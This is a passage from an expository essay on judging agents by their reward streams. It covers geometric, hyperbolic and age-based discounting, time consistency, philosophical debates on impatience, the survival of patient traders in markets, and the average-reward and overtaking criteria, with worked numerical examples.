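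An example from Lauwers shows that making the judge more patient does not remove this limit. Each generation decides how much of a forest to cut. Under a sustainable plan, every generation gets a utility of 0.25 forever. Under a felling plan, the first n generations spare the forest and get 0.1 each, the next n cut it at full capacity and get 1 each, and all later generations get nothing. With weights scaled to add up to 1, the sustainable plan scores 0.25 and the felling plan scores 0.1 + 0.9γⁿ − γ²ⁿ, which peaks at 0.3025 when γⁿ = 0.45.

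At γ = 0.95, the best felling plan has n = 16, and the forest is gone after 32 generations. At γ = 0.99, it has n = 79, and the forest lasts for 158 generations. This plan still has a higher discounted total than the sustainable plan, so raising γ to 0.99 only delays the forest's destruction. Without discounting, the sustainable plan's cumulative total would overtake that of the n = 79 plan at generation 348 and stay ahead permanently.

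With other discount functions, the effective horizon can grow. Hutter compares several whose weights depend on the step number k, counted from the start of the agent's life. The last two columns below follow from his formulas, with γ = 0.95 for the geometric case and ε = 0.5 for the power case.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon from step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
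| Geometric | γᵏ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power | 1/k^(1+ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | 300 | 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln²k) | about k² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the quadratic case, each weight 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. The weights from step 2k onwards add up to 1/(2k), which is half as much. An agent at step k therefore has half of its remaining weight in the next k steps.

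Power discounts have no built-in time scale because the relative weight of two steps depends only on the ratio between their numbers. Step 20 has the same weight relative to step 10 as step 2,000 has relative to step 1,000. Under geometric discounting, the relative weight depends on the difference between the numbers, so a gap of ten steps always reduces the weight by the same factor. Hutter finds power discounts appealing because nobody has to choose a global time scale beforehand. He suggests that people are similar, since someone aged k usually doesn't plan for much more than the next k years.

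However, the agent's age now acts as the horizon. Suppose an agent with quadratic weights has reached step k and can earn either 1 per step from now on, or nothing for n steps and 2 per step after that. The first option is worth 1/k and the second 2/(k + n), so the agent waits only if the delay n is shorter than its age k. It rejects a ten-step delay at step 5 but accepts one at step 50. A judge who uses these weights must decide which moment counts as step 1, and that decision can change the ranking. Judged from step 1, the late starter B loses to A for every delay of two steps or more.

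Lattimore and Hutter give a practical reason for a growing horizon. If an agent learning which of several options gives the most reward discounts geometrically, it eventually has no incentive to explore, because much of the benefit would come so late that discounting makes it negligible. Its regret against the best option can then grow in proportion to time. Under certain conditions, regret grows more slowly with a more farsighted discount function.

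### Plans that change with the date

In many models of human choice, the weight of a reward depends only on how far in the future it is. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward at a delay of t by 1/(1 + κt), where κ measures impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. With κ = 1 per week, the immediate $20 is worth 20 and the later $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5. Viewed three years (156 weeks) earlier, they are worth 20/157 ≈ 0.13 and 50/160 ≈ 0.31.

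| Weeks until the $20 | Value of the $20 | Value of the $50 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.31 | $50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.57 | $50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0 | 20 | 12.5 | $20 |

For three years, someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the $50, but they take the $20 when it becomes available, so their preference is not time-consistent. Under geometric discounting, the ratio of the discounted value of the $50 to that of the $20 is 2.5γ³ at every date, so the preference never reverses.

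Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and Laibson popularised in 1997. It gives the present a weight of 1 and later steps weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. β lowers the weight of every reward that is not immediate, while δ works like an ordinary discount factor. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, an agent prefers a reward of 10 now to a reward of 15 at the next step, which is worth only 8.9 to it now. One step earlier, the same agent prefers the 15, which is then worth 8.8, to the 10, which is worth 5.9. Under these weights, a preference can reverse only when one of the rewards becomes immediate.

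A fixed planning depth can do more damage. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward at step k is (k − 1)/k, so it rises from 0 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and on towards 1. The agent plans over two steps, the present one and the next, and gives both the same weight. At every step it compares (k − 1)/k now with k/(k + 1) at the next step, finds the later reward larger and waits. It therefore never collects anything, although it could have had almost 1.

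An agent with a fixed final step m does not have this problem, because it waits until step m and collects (m − 1)/m. A geometric discounter also collects eventually. Waiting from step k to k + 1 multiplies its discounted reward by γk²/(k² − 1), so waiting is better only while k² is less than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the agent collects 4/5 at step 5. At γ = 0.99, it collects about 9/10 at step 10 or 11, which are equally good.

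Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, as the agent that never collects does. This seems to rarely cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because most games don't offer rewards of this kind.

In 1956 Strotz showed that if weights depend only on delay, an agent is sure to stick to its plans in every situation only if it discounts geometrically. People often take this to mean that constant-rate discounting is the only consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general result, which also covers agents whose discount function changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

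d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In words, the weights of the remaining steps must keep the proportions they had at the start. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any comparison. It is also necessary, because if the relative weight of two steps changed between two dates, one could choose a reward for each step so that the agent prefers one reward at the earlier date and the other at the later date.

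Strotz's conclusion follows if the weights also depend only on delay. Moving forward one step must then multiply every remaining weight by the same number, and only geometric weights have this property. Without that requirement, many other discount functions are consistent, including those with a fixed final date and power discounts based on the agent's age. The agent with quadratic weights rejects a ten-step delay at step 5 and accepts one at step 50, but these are choices about different steps, and it never reverses an earlier plan. Time consistency therefore does not favour one horizon over another.

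The distinction also clarifies Koopmans' stationarity axiom, which relates the rankings of two pairs of streams on the same date and places no condition on later choices. Stationarity follows from time consistency only if the agent also applies the same ranking at every age. Samuelson noticed the connection early. Fievet quotes Samuelson's remark that his equations still hold if the person always discounts from the present moment instead of from the beginning of the period.

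Someone who knows that their preferences will change can take precautions. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, expecting to be tempted in the evening. When such a commitment is impossible, theorists treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game and look for a plan that none of them will want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such plans exist in their model. They also show that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses only a little value by changing its plans. *Being serious about non-commitment* studies the same problem in continuous time, with a discount function that mixes two constant rates.

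### Why the rate might fall with delay

A declining discount rate can result from not knowing how great a risk is. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out an argument that Sozou published in 1998. If an agent faces a known, constant risk λ of not surviving to collect a reward, it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), which gives discounting at a constant rate. Now suppose the agent does not know λ but believes that low values are more likely than high ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival probability over this belief gives

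∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the hyperbolic discount function. The rate falls because an agent that survives for a long time probably faced a low risk. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, but they would wait the extra day if the choice were between day 365 and day 366. A stranger who has kept the promise for a year is unlikely to break it on the following day.

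Sozou's argument explains why someone might treat near and distant pairs of rewards differently when choosing between them today, but not why they would later change their mind if they learn from having survived. After the agent survives for a time s, its belief about λ is still exponential, but the mean has fallen to k/(1 + ks). Its discount function for a further delay t is then (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)). This keeps the relative weights of rewards at any two future dates the same as before, so the agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. In the earlier example with κ = 1 per week, an agent that has survived for three years values $50 in three weeks at about $49 and still prefers it to an immediate $20. A reversal occurs only if the agent returns to its original belief each time it chooses.

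The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same averaging to the distant future. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes his setting, in which a planner who is unsure which constant discount rate is right uses the average of the possible discount functions. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, the average function falls at 3% a year at first, 1.5% after 50 years, and about 1.1% after 100 years. By then the 5% function is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining value comes from the 1% function, and the rate approaches the lowest one the planner thinks possible.

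This last result depends on every possible discount function having a constant rate. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) examines a planner who is unsure which of several hyperbolic functions is right. In that case, the long-run value of κ is the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible values. If κ is equally likely to be 1 or 4, it tends to 1.6 instead of 1. At long delays each function is close to 1/(κt), so none becomes negligible relative to the others.

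A judge who is uncertain about the risk must therefore still choose a horizon, because the result depends on how likely the judge thinks each level of risk is. Hyperbolic weights also fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. The running total never reaches half of an infinite sum, so these weights have no effective horizon, and they give both A and B an infinite score. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by raising the denominator 1 + κt to a power greater than 1, which makes the effective horizon finite.

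### How people discount

There is extensive evidence that people do not discount at a constant rate, but it is unclear what they do instead. Fedus and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s onwards in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discounted roughly hyperbolically, but add that other researchers dispute the hyperbolic formula's accuracy. The measured rate also varies with the size of the reward, so a preference reversal that appears with $1 million and $1.1 million might not appear with $1 and $1.10. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* cites a comprehensive review which concluded that the discounted-sum model has "little empirical support".

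Lattimore and Hutter also observe that children plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults think about retirement too, and they cite experimental estimates of discount rates that support the idea that discounting changes with age. This is a problem for any model that applies one discount function throughout life, whether geometric or hyperbolic.

The experimental results also have several possible explanations. Fedus and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Maskin, who showed in 2005 that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce preference reversals even when there is no risk of losing it. In addition, people answering questions such as the one about $20 and $50 usually make both choices on the same day. A person who prefers the $20 now but prefers the $50 when both rewards are delayed by three years violates stationarity. That person is also time-inconsistent only if they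 switch to the $20 once the three years have passed.

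## Whose horizon counts: the agent's or the judge's

In the comparisons so far, the judge chose the evaluation horizon or the discount factor, and the agents' own attitudes to delay made no difference. But people differ in how they discount the future, and other agents can too, so an agent can do well by its own standard and badly by the judge's.

Suppose the steady agent A and the late starter B, with its delay of ten steps, could each have chosen either course. Suppose also that A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.95. A's course is worth more at 0.9 and B's is worth more at 0.95, so each agent chose the better course by its own standard and would have done worse by copying the other.

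### Can both agents succeed completely?

The example suggests an argument that there may be no answer to the question of which agent did better:

1. An agent succeeds to the extent that it gets what it aims at.
2. An agent's aims include how much later rewards matter to it compared with earlier ones.
3. Two agents with different discount factors can therefore both succeed completely, each by its own standard.
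4. No common scale compares success by one agent's standard with success by another's.
5. So neither agent did better than the other, and they did not do equally well either.

Not everyone accepts that success means getting what one aims at. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for them, and should care equally about all parts of their future. On this theory, someone can achieve everything they aimed at and still do badly. The disagreement shrinks if what is best for people is getting what they want. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with it on a Monday, simply because he hates pain on Mondays. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, the Tuesday operation is in one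 way better for him.

Success by an agent's own standard also depends on how much the agent wants, so an agent that wants nothing succeeds whatever happens. This standard is useful for finding mistakes, because it shows how well an agent's choices fit its aims, but someone deciding which of two research teams to fund usually wants to know what each will produce.

Some agents also have more than one standard of their own. The hyperbolic discounter of the previous section spends three years planning to wait for $50 and then takes $20. That choice was a failure by the standard this person held beforehand, but a success by the one they held when choosing.

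Only some discounting reflects an attitude to delay that is part of the agent's aims. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) lists three ordinary reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 next year: the money can earn interest, the person may expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar would matter less, and the person may die before then. None of these is a preference about time itself. Ahmed reserves the term "pure time preference" for someone who prefers an earlier benefit even though the later one is certain and just as good.

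If an agent discounts because of risk, its discount factor reflects a belief about that risk, and the belief can be false. Suppose an agent wants as much total reward as possible and uses a discount factor of 0.94 because it expects a 6% chance at each step that the task will end. If the true chance is 4%, the agent should use 0.96. A second agent with the same aim and the right estimate will make better choices, judged by the total reward they both want.

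Farsighted agents are plausibly more successful whatever their goals if "farsighted" means able to work out consequences further ahead. Of two chess programs that both aim to win, the one that searches more deeply will usually win more games. But "farsighted" can also mean having a higher discount factor. If two agents with different discount factors both choose perfectly by their own standards, the more patient one has a different goal and is no better at reaching it.

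One could put the agents on a common scale by dividing the value each obtained by the most it could have obtained, using its own discount factor for both. A and B both score 100%. If each had taken the other's course, A would have scored about 70% and B about 84%, so the scale appears to rank mistakes as well. But those two scores depend on setting zero at no reward. If zero is instead the value of the worse of the two available courses, both mistakes score 0%.

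Agents with different discount factors can still agree about many pairs of streams. Both A and B would prefer a stream of 2 at every step to either of their own. All agents with falling weights prefer a stream that passes the every-T test. The argument therefore leaves two agents unranked only if their standards conflict. Even then, a judge's purpose may settle the ranking. For example, an employer who needs results within ten steps has a reason to prefer A, however B discounts later rewards.

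### Impatience as a taste or a defect

A judge could disregard the agents' own standards if impatience were a defect. Economists often treat it as a taste, and Koopmans' axioms allow every discount factor between 0 and 1. Many philosophers disagree. Podgorski quotes Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in 1884 that whether a moment comes earlier or later is not by itself a reasonable ground for caring more about it. In 1928, the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributed it to weakness of imagination. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes John Rawls, who agreed with Sidgwick that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life.

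If they are right, judges can weight every step of a life equally and treat any other weighting as an error. For a person, this means adding up the whole life, so the horizon is the length of that life. Equal weights cannot rank the endless streams A and B, because both totals are infinite.

Podgorski sets out the main recent argument for neutrality, which draws on Sullivan (2018). It holds that a rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, those that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. Whether an experience comes soon or much later is arbitrary in this sense, so it is irrational to prefer a smaller pleasure merely because it comes sooner.

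Sullivan considers the ban on arbitrary preferences a basic requirement of consistency. Podgorski argues that it is not inconsistent to prefer apples to oranges for no reason, as it would be to prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. David Hume held that reason can condemn a preference only if the preference rests on a false belief or leads to the wrong means. Podgorski also cites Lowry and Peterson, who accept that there can be reasons for preferences but hold that a preference with no reason for or against it is permissible. The argument from arbitrariness therefore works only for those who already think that preferences need reasons.

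Some philosophers look for a reason to care less about the distant future. Ahmed examines one that Parfit proposed. Memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits connect a person to their future self, and these connections usually weaken with time. Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about a future self with fewer of them.

Podgorski tests this proposal with the case of Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours while the pill is working. If a weaker connection were a reason to care less about pain, Jekyll would have a reason to choose the longer operation. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that he should choose the shorter one.

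Ahmed objects that connections of different kinds probably fade at different rates, so the discount rate would not be constant. Suppose half of a person's connections are short-lived and halve in number every year, while the rest halve every ten years. About 28% of all connections disappear in the first year, but only about 7% of those left after ten years disappear in the eleventh, because few short-lived ones remain. If the person cares about the future in proportion to these connections, and discounts in the same way at every date, their plans will change as time passes.

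Ahmed shows how such a person can lose through their own choices. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday, when Wednesday is a day away, she values it at 0.2.

| Day | Offer | Value to Alice in Wednesday units | Wednesday and Thursday afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Give up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | Gains 24, loses 20 | 40 and 90 |
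| Tuesday | Give up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | Gains 10, loses 8 | 50 and 50 |

She accepts both offers and ends up 10 units worse off on each day. Knowing about the second offer in advance does not help her. If she declined the Monday offer, she would still accept the Tuesday one and finish with 70 and 20. On Monday she values that outcome at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. Accepting both offers gives her 50 and 50, which she values at 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90, so she accepts the first offer.

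A judge needs no horizon or discount factor to see that 50 and 50 is worse than 60 and 60. It is less clear that Alice's preferences are irrational. She loses only because she discounts the same way on Tuesday as on Monday, and Podgorski points out that she would avoid the loss if she became more patient in the meantime. He also reports two objections. Levi and Hedden object that Alice never controls both choices at once, and Pettigrew that no other set of preferences would serve her better in every situation. A perfectly patient Alice would avoid the trap, but she would also turn down some early rewards that the actual Alice wants when they are the only offer she gets.

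In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene distinguishes three views of preferring nearer rewards: it is never rational, it is rational only if the agent's plans stay consistent over time, or it is rational even if they do not. The second view is common among social scientists, but Greene thinks it is unstable, because the philosopher Callender's arguments suggest that anyone who accepts consistent impatience should accept the inconsistent kind too. If so, the judge must either correct all impatience or accept even Alice's. In her case, the judge must also decide which day's preferences count.

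### An agent that cares only about the present

An agent with the shortest possible horizon is a test of how far a judge should accept an agent's own standard. An agent with no horizon at all has no reason to do anything, like a rock. An agent that cares only about the reward at the present step can still be competent, because it can find and take the action with the highest immediate reward. Its goal looks strange, but people have short-lived goals too, such as wanting an ice cream in the next half hour and not caring about having one afterwards.

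One objection is that an agent with such a short horizon keeps changing its plans. This may happen if the horizon moves forward over time, as with Hutter's agent, which kept postponing its reward, but an agent whose horizon is a fixed date has no reason to change them.

A moving horizon of two steps is enough to make an agent lose as Alice does. Suppose an agent always gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. It is due to receive 60 at each of steps 2 and 3. At step 1, it gives up 10 at step 3, which does not yet matter to it, for 1 more at step 2. At step 2, it gives up 5 at that step for 6 more at step 3. It ends up with 56 at each of the two steps instead of 60.

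An agent that cares only about the present step cannot lose in this way if it makes only trades it strictly prefers. Its first trade raises its reward at the step when it trades, and it never accepts a later trade that takes this gain away. By this test, a horizon of one step is safer than a moving horizon of two. The agent may still give up a huge future reward for a tiny immediate one, but only a judge who cares about the future will call that a mistake.

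### Do patient agents end up with everything?

Even if impatience is only a taste, agents who share an economy compete for the same resources. Impatient agents borrow and spend while patient ones lend and save, so the patient may eventually own everything. If they do, that outcome might seem to rank the agents independently of anyone's taste.

Suppose every unit saved becomes R units in the next period. In the standard model, a household with discount factor β plans to consume more over time if βR is above 1 and less if it is below 1. With a return of 5%, βR is 1.008 for a household with β = 0.96 and 0.987 for one with β = 0.94, so the more patient household accumulates wealth and the less patient one runs its wealth down. As capital accumulates, the return falls until it reaches about 4.2%, where 0.96 × R = 1. The more patient household then keeps its wealth constant, but the return is still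 too low for the less patient one to save.

Hayashi uses the term "Ramsey conjecture", after Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, for the prediction that all but the most patient households lose out in the long run. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) derived a version of it for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

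The prediction can fail if new households keep arriving. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy in which newcomers start with nothing and existing households don't consider them. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient households own all the capital or some less patient ones own part of it. The prediction also assumes that patience never changes, but Hayashi treats it as something that develops within the economy.

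Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, add uncertainty about the future and ask which consumers survive. A consumer vanishes if their consumption tends to zero. They prove that if an allocation is Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. The result covers economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims to consumption at every date and in every possible event.

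Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a single number for the case where each period's event is an independent draw. A trader's survival index is

log β − Σ ρ(s) log(ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s)),

where ρ(s) is the true probability of event s and ρᵢ(s) is the probability that trader i gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Every trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes.

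Patience can therefore make up for less accurate beliefs. Suppose a trader with β = 0.94 knows that a coin is fair. A trader with β = 0.96 who thinks heads has a 60% chance has a slightly higher index, −0.0612 against −0.0619, and ends up with everything. If the more patient trader thinks the chance is 61%, the index falls to −0.0656 and that trader vanishes. With equal discount factors, the trader with the more accurate beliefs survives, a result related to the theory of log-optimal betting.

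When two traders have equal indices, neither stays ahead permanently. For example, two equally patient traders have equal indices if one thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and the other thinks 40%, because their errors are the same size. Each will keep having periods when it consumes nearly everything and periods when it consumes almost nothing. With more than two traders and more than three possible events, a trader with the highest index can vanish if its beliefs lie between those of others with the same index.

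These results require the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds or grow only slowly. They also depend on complete markets. Without them, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the trader with the best beliefs may lose. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a trader who is far too optimistic saves too much and, as a result, eventually dominates the economy.

### Two consumers who both prefer their own path

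Suppose two consumers each receive 50 units in every period and can trade present for future consumption. Both have logarithmic utility, so each further unit matters less to them, and both have the same beliefs. One has a discount factor of 0.96 and the other 0.94. In Blume and Easley's model, the patient consumer's consumption divided by the impatient one's is then

k × (0.96/0.94)ᵗ

after t periods, where the constant k depends on their starting wealth. The factor 0.96/0.94 is only about 1.021, but over 100 periods it multiplies the ratio by 8.2.

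A consumer with logarithmic utility spends a share 1 − β of their wealth in the first period, which is 4% for the patient consumer and 6% for the less patient one. If both start with equal wealth, k is therefore 4%/6%, or 2/3.

| Period | Patient consumer (0.96) | Impatient consumer (0.94) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.67 |
| 21 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 1.02 |
| 51 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 1.91 |
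| 101 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 5.47 |
| 201 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 44.9 |

Each consumer prefers their own path. They started with the same wealth and faced the same prices, so each could have bought the other's path or kept the 50 units a period, but chose not to. The impatient consumer gave up later consumption for more at the start, and was neither cheated nor mistaken in doing so.

A judge who adds up consumption ranks the impatient consumer ahead for the first 39 periods and the patient one ahead from the 40th. A judge who adds up discounted utility prefers the impatient consumer's path if γ is below about 0.951 and the patient consumer's if γ is higher. Trading has only turned the consumers' difference in taste into two reward streams that cross, like those of A and B.

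The results on survival predict who will own most of the economy at late dates, and therefore whose beliefs will determine prices. That matters to an agent whose goals lie far in the future, because it will need resources then. But such an agent would not have a discount factor of 0.94, so its own standard already gives it a reason to save.

How well a market serves people is a separate question from who survives in it. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a welfare criterion for ranking market structures when people disagree about probabilities, and describe circumstances in which restricting trade is better. Their criterion addresses disagreement about probabilities, so it does not settle how to compare people who differ only in patience.

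Measuring success by survival also means judging by the long run. The measure requires no particular T, but it depends only on consumption in the limit. Changing either person's consumption in any finite number of periods would not change the verdict, even if the impatient consumer had received all 100 units in each of the first thousand periods.

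## Judging by the long run: average reward and overtaking

Like survival in a market, average reward depends only on the limit. The steady agent A averages 1 and the late starter B averages 2, however long B's delay is. Overtaking, the main alternative, counts every reward and ranks one agent above another if its cumulative total stays ahead from some step on. Neither method needs a chosen T, but both leave some questions open.

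### When there is no average

The running average S_T/T is defined at every T, but it may not converge as T grows. In an example from Hutter, an agent earns 1 per step for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each run doubling in length. The table compares this agent with one that earns 0.5 at every step.

| T | Streaky agent's total | Running average | Lead over the 0.5 agent |
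|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 | −2.5 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.33 | −10.5 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.67 | 21.5 |

The running average swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever because each new run makes up more than half of all the steps so far. The lead switches after every run and gets larger each time. If the runs instead last 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, they still grow without limit, but each new run's share of the steps so far shrinks toward zero, and the running average settles at 1/2.

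Even when a reward stream has no average, its running average has a lower limit and an upper limit, the lowest and highest values that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to as T grows. The average reward exists when the two limits are equal. For the streaky agent they are 1/3 and 2/3, so it ranks below the agent that earns 0.5 if we compare lower limits and above it if we compare upper limits.

The lower limit is the usual substitute. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, calls it "rather crude" and notes that nobody had derived it from conditions on preferences. It can also undervalue agents that complement each other. Suppose a second agent earns 1 exactly when the streaky agent earns nothing. Each has a lower limit of 1/3, so a judge who assesses agents one at a time would replace both with agents that earn 0.4 at every step. Together, the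 original agents earn 1 per step, but the replacements earn only 0.8. Marinacci does not treat this as a defect. He takes it as an axiom that a mixture of two equally good streams is at least as good as either, which amounts to a dislike of swings in reward.

Marinacci proposes the Polya Index, which averages rewards over only the last fraction of the elapsed time, say the last 1%, takes the lower limit, and then shrinks that fraction towards zero. The index equals the average reward whenever that exists. But it gives the streaky agent a value of 0, because at the end of every run of zeros, the last 1% of steps all earn zero. It therefore ranks the streaky agent below one that earns 0.2 at every step, although the streaky agent's running average never falls below 1/3 and its total reward is higher at every T.

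### What the average ignores

As noted earlier, changing finitely many rewards does not change the average. The average can also stay the same when the total loss grows without limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step except the square-numbered ones (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where it earns nothing. After a million steps it is 1,000 behind A, and the gap keeps growing. But after T steps the gap is only about √T, a share of T that shrinks to zero as T grows, so both agents average 1.

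Early actions can still affect average reward. What an agent earns in its first steps doesn't count, but the lasting effects of those steps do. If a wrong turn at step 1 leaves an agent earning 1 per step from then on instead of 2, its average is 1 instead of 2. Much of the theory assumes an ergodic environment, which roughly means that an agent can always get back to where it was. Hutter objects that the real world is not ergodic, since someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

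Suppose a machine yields 1 per step. Its owner can test it for ten steps, earning nothing, and then run it at 1.5 per step. If the test is safe, it raises the long-run average reward from 1 to 1.5, and would do so even if it took a million steps. Now suppose that each step of testing has a 5% chance of destroying the machine. The machine survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so the expected long-run average is about 0.9, which is worse than not testing. At this level of risk, testing raises the expected average only if it takes seven steps or fewer. Judging by average reward therefore allows for very long delays, but not for permanent damage.

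### Average reward and discounting

Average reward and discounting can disagree about A and B, but Hutter proves that they agree in the distant future if both converge. He defines the future discounted value at step k as the weighted average of all rewards from step k onwards, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. If this value approaches a limit as k grows, and the average reward exists, the two are equal. This holds for any stream of bounded rewards and any discount function whose weights never rise and have a finite sum.

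Either limit can exist without the other. The table shows three reward streams, using the discount functions compared earlier. Where there is no limit, the table gives the range of the long-run swings.

| Stream | Average reward | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | none (0.47 to 0.53) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 1/2 | none (0 to 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
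| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | none (1/3 to 2/3) | none (0 to 1) | none (1/3 to 2/3) | 1/2 |

Whether the future discounted value converges when the average reward does depends on how fast the effective horizon grows with k. For streams of runs of ones and zeros, the average reward can exist only if each run becomes a vanishing share of the elapsed time. If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to k, it eventually covers many such runs, so the future discounted value converges too. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same length, so once the runs are long enough, it covers only the current one.

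The converse holds if the effective horizon grows at most in proportion to k. The future discounted value can then converge only if the runs become short compared with the horizon, and therefore with the elapsed time, so the average reward converges too. Under quadratic and other power discounts, the horizon grows in proportion to k, so either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter states these conditions in terms of the remaining weight divided by the current weight and shows that they cannot be weakened.

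The requirement that weights never rise also matters. If the stream is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a judge gives weight only to the even steps, the discounted value is always 0, while the average is 1/2.

Despite the theorem, discounting can still favour the agent with the lower average reward when agents are compared at the start. At step 1, a judge with γ = 0.9 prefers A. From step 11 onwards, A's future discounted value is 1 and B's is 2 under every discount function, in line with their averages. The two methods agree in the limit because neither then depends on the rewards from the early steps.

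In an older result, the judge stays at step 1 and γ increases instead. Marinacci credits Frobenius with proving that if the average reward exists, the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches it as γ approaches 1. Littlewood proved that, for bounded rewards, the average also exists whenever this scaled sum converges. The streaky agent has no long-run average reward, so its scaled sum doesn't converge as γ approaches 1.

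### Overtaking

The economists von Weizsäcker and Atsumi introduced overtaking in 1965. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2026) calls one version the catching-up criterion. Under this criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if its cumulative total is at least as large at every step from some point on. The first stream is better if the second is not also at least as good as the first.

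Operations researchers often use a slightly more lenient version, in which a stream may stay behind as long as its deficit shrinks to zero. An agent that always trails by 1/T then counts as equally good.

As noted earlier, Bowling and colleagues showed that an agent with a higher average reward eventually takes a permanent lead in total reward. Overtaking therefore agrees with average reward when the averages differ, and it can also rank agents in many cases where the averages are equal or do not exist.

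| One agent | Its rival | Average reward | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | Nothing for 10 steps, then 2 | Rival is higher | Rival leads from T = 21 |
| 1 at every step | The same, plus 1 extra at step 1 | Tie | Rival always leads |
| 1 at every step | The same, but nothing at square-numbered steps | Tie | Rival always trails, by more and more |
| Streaky agent | The same, plus 0.1 at every step | Neither has one | Rival always leads |
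| Streaky agent | 0.5 at every step | Only the rival has one | Lead changes forever |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Tie | Rival is behind or level |

Overtaking can rank the streaky agent against an improved version of itself because the ranking depends only on the difference between their reward streams, which is simple even though neither stream has an average.

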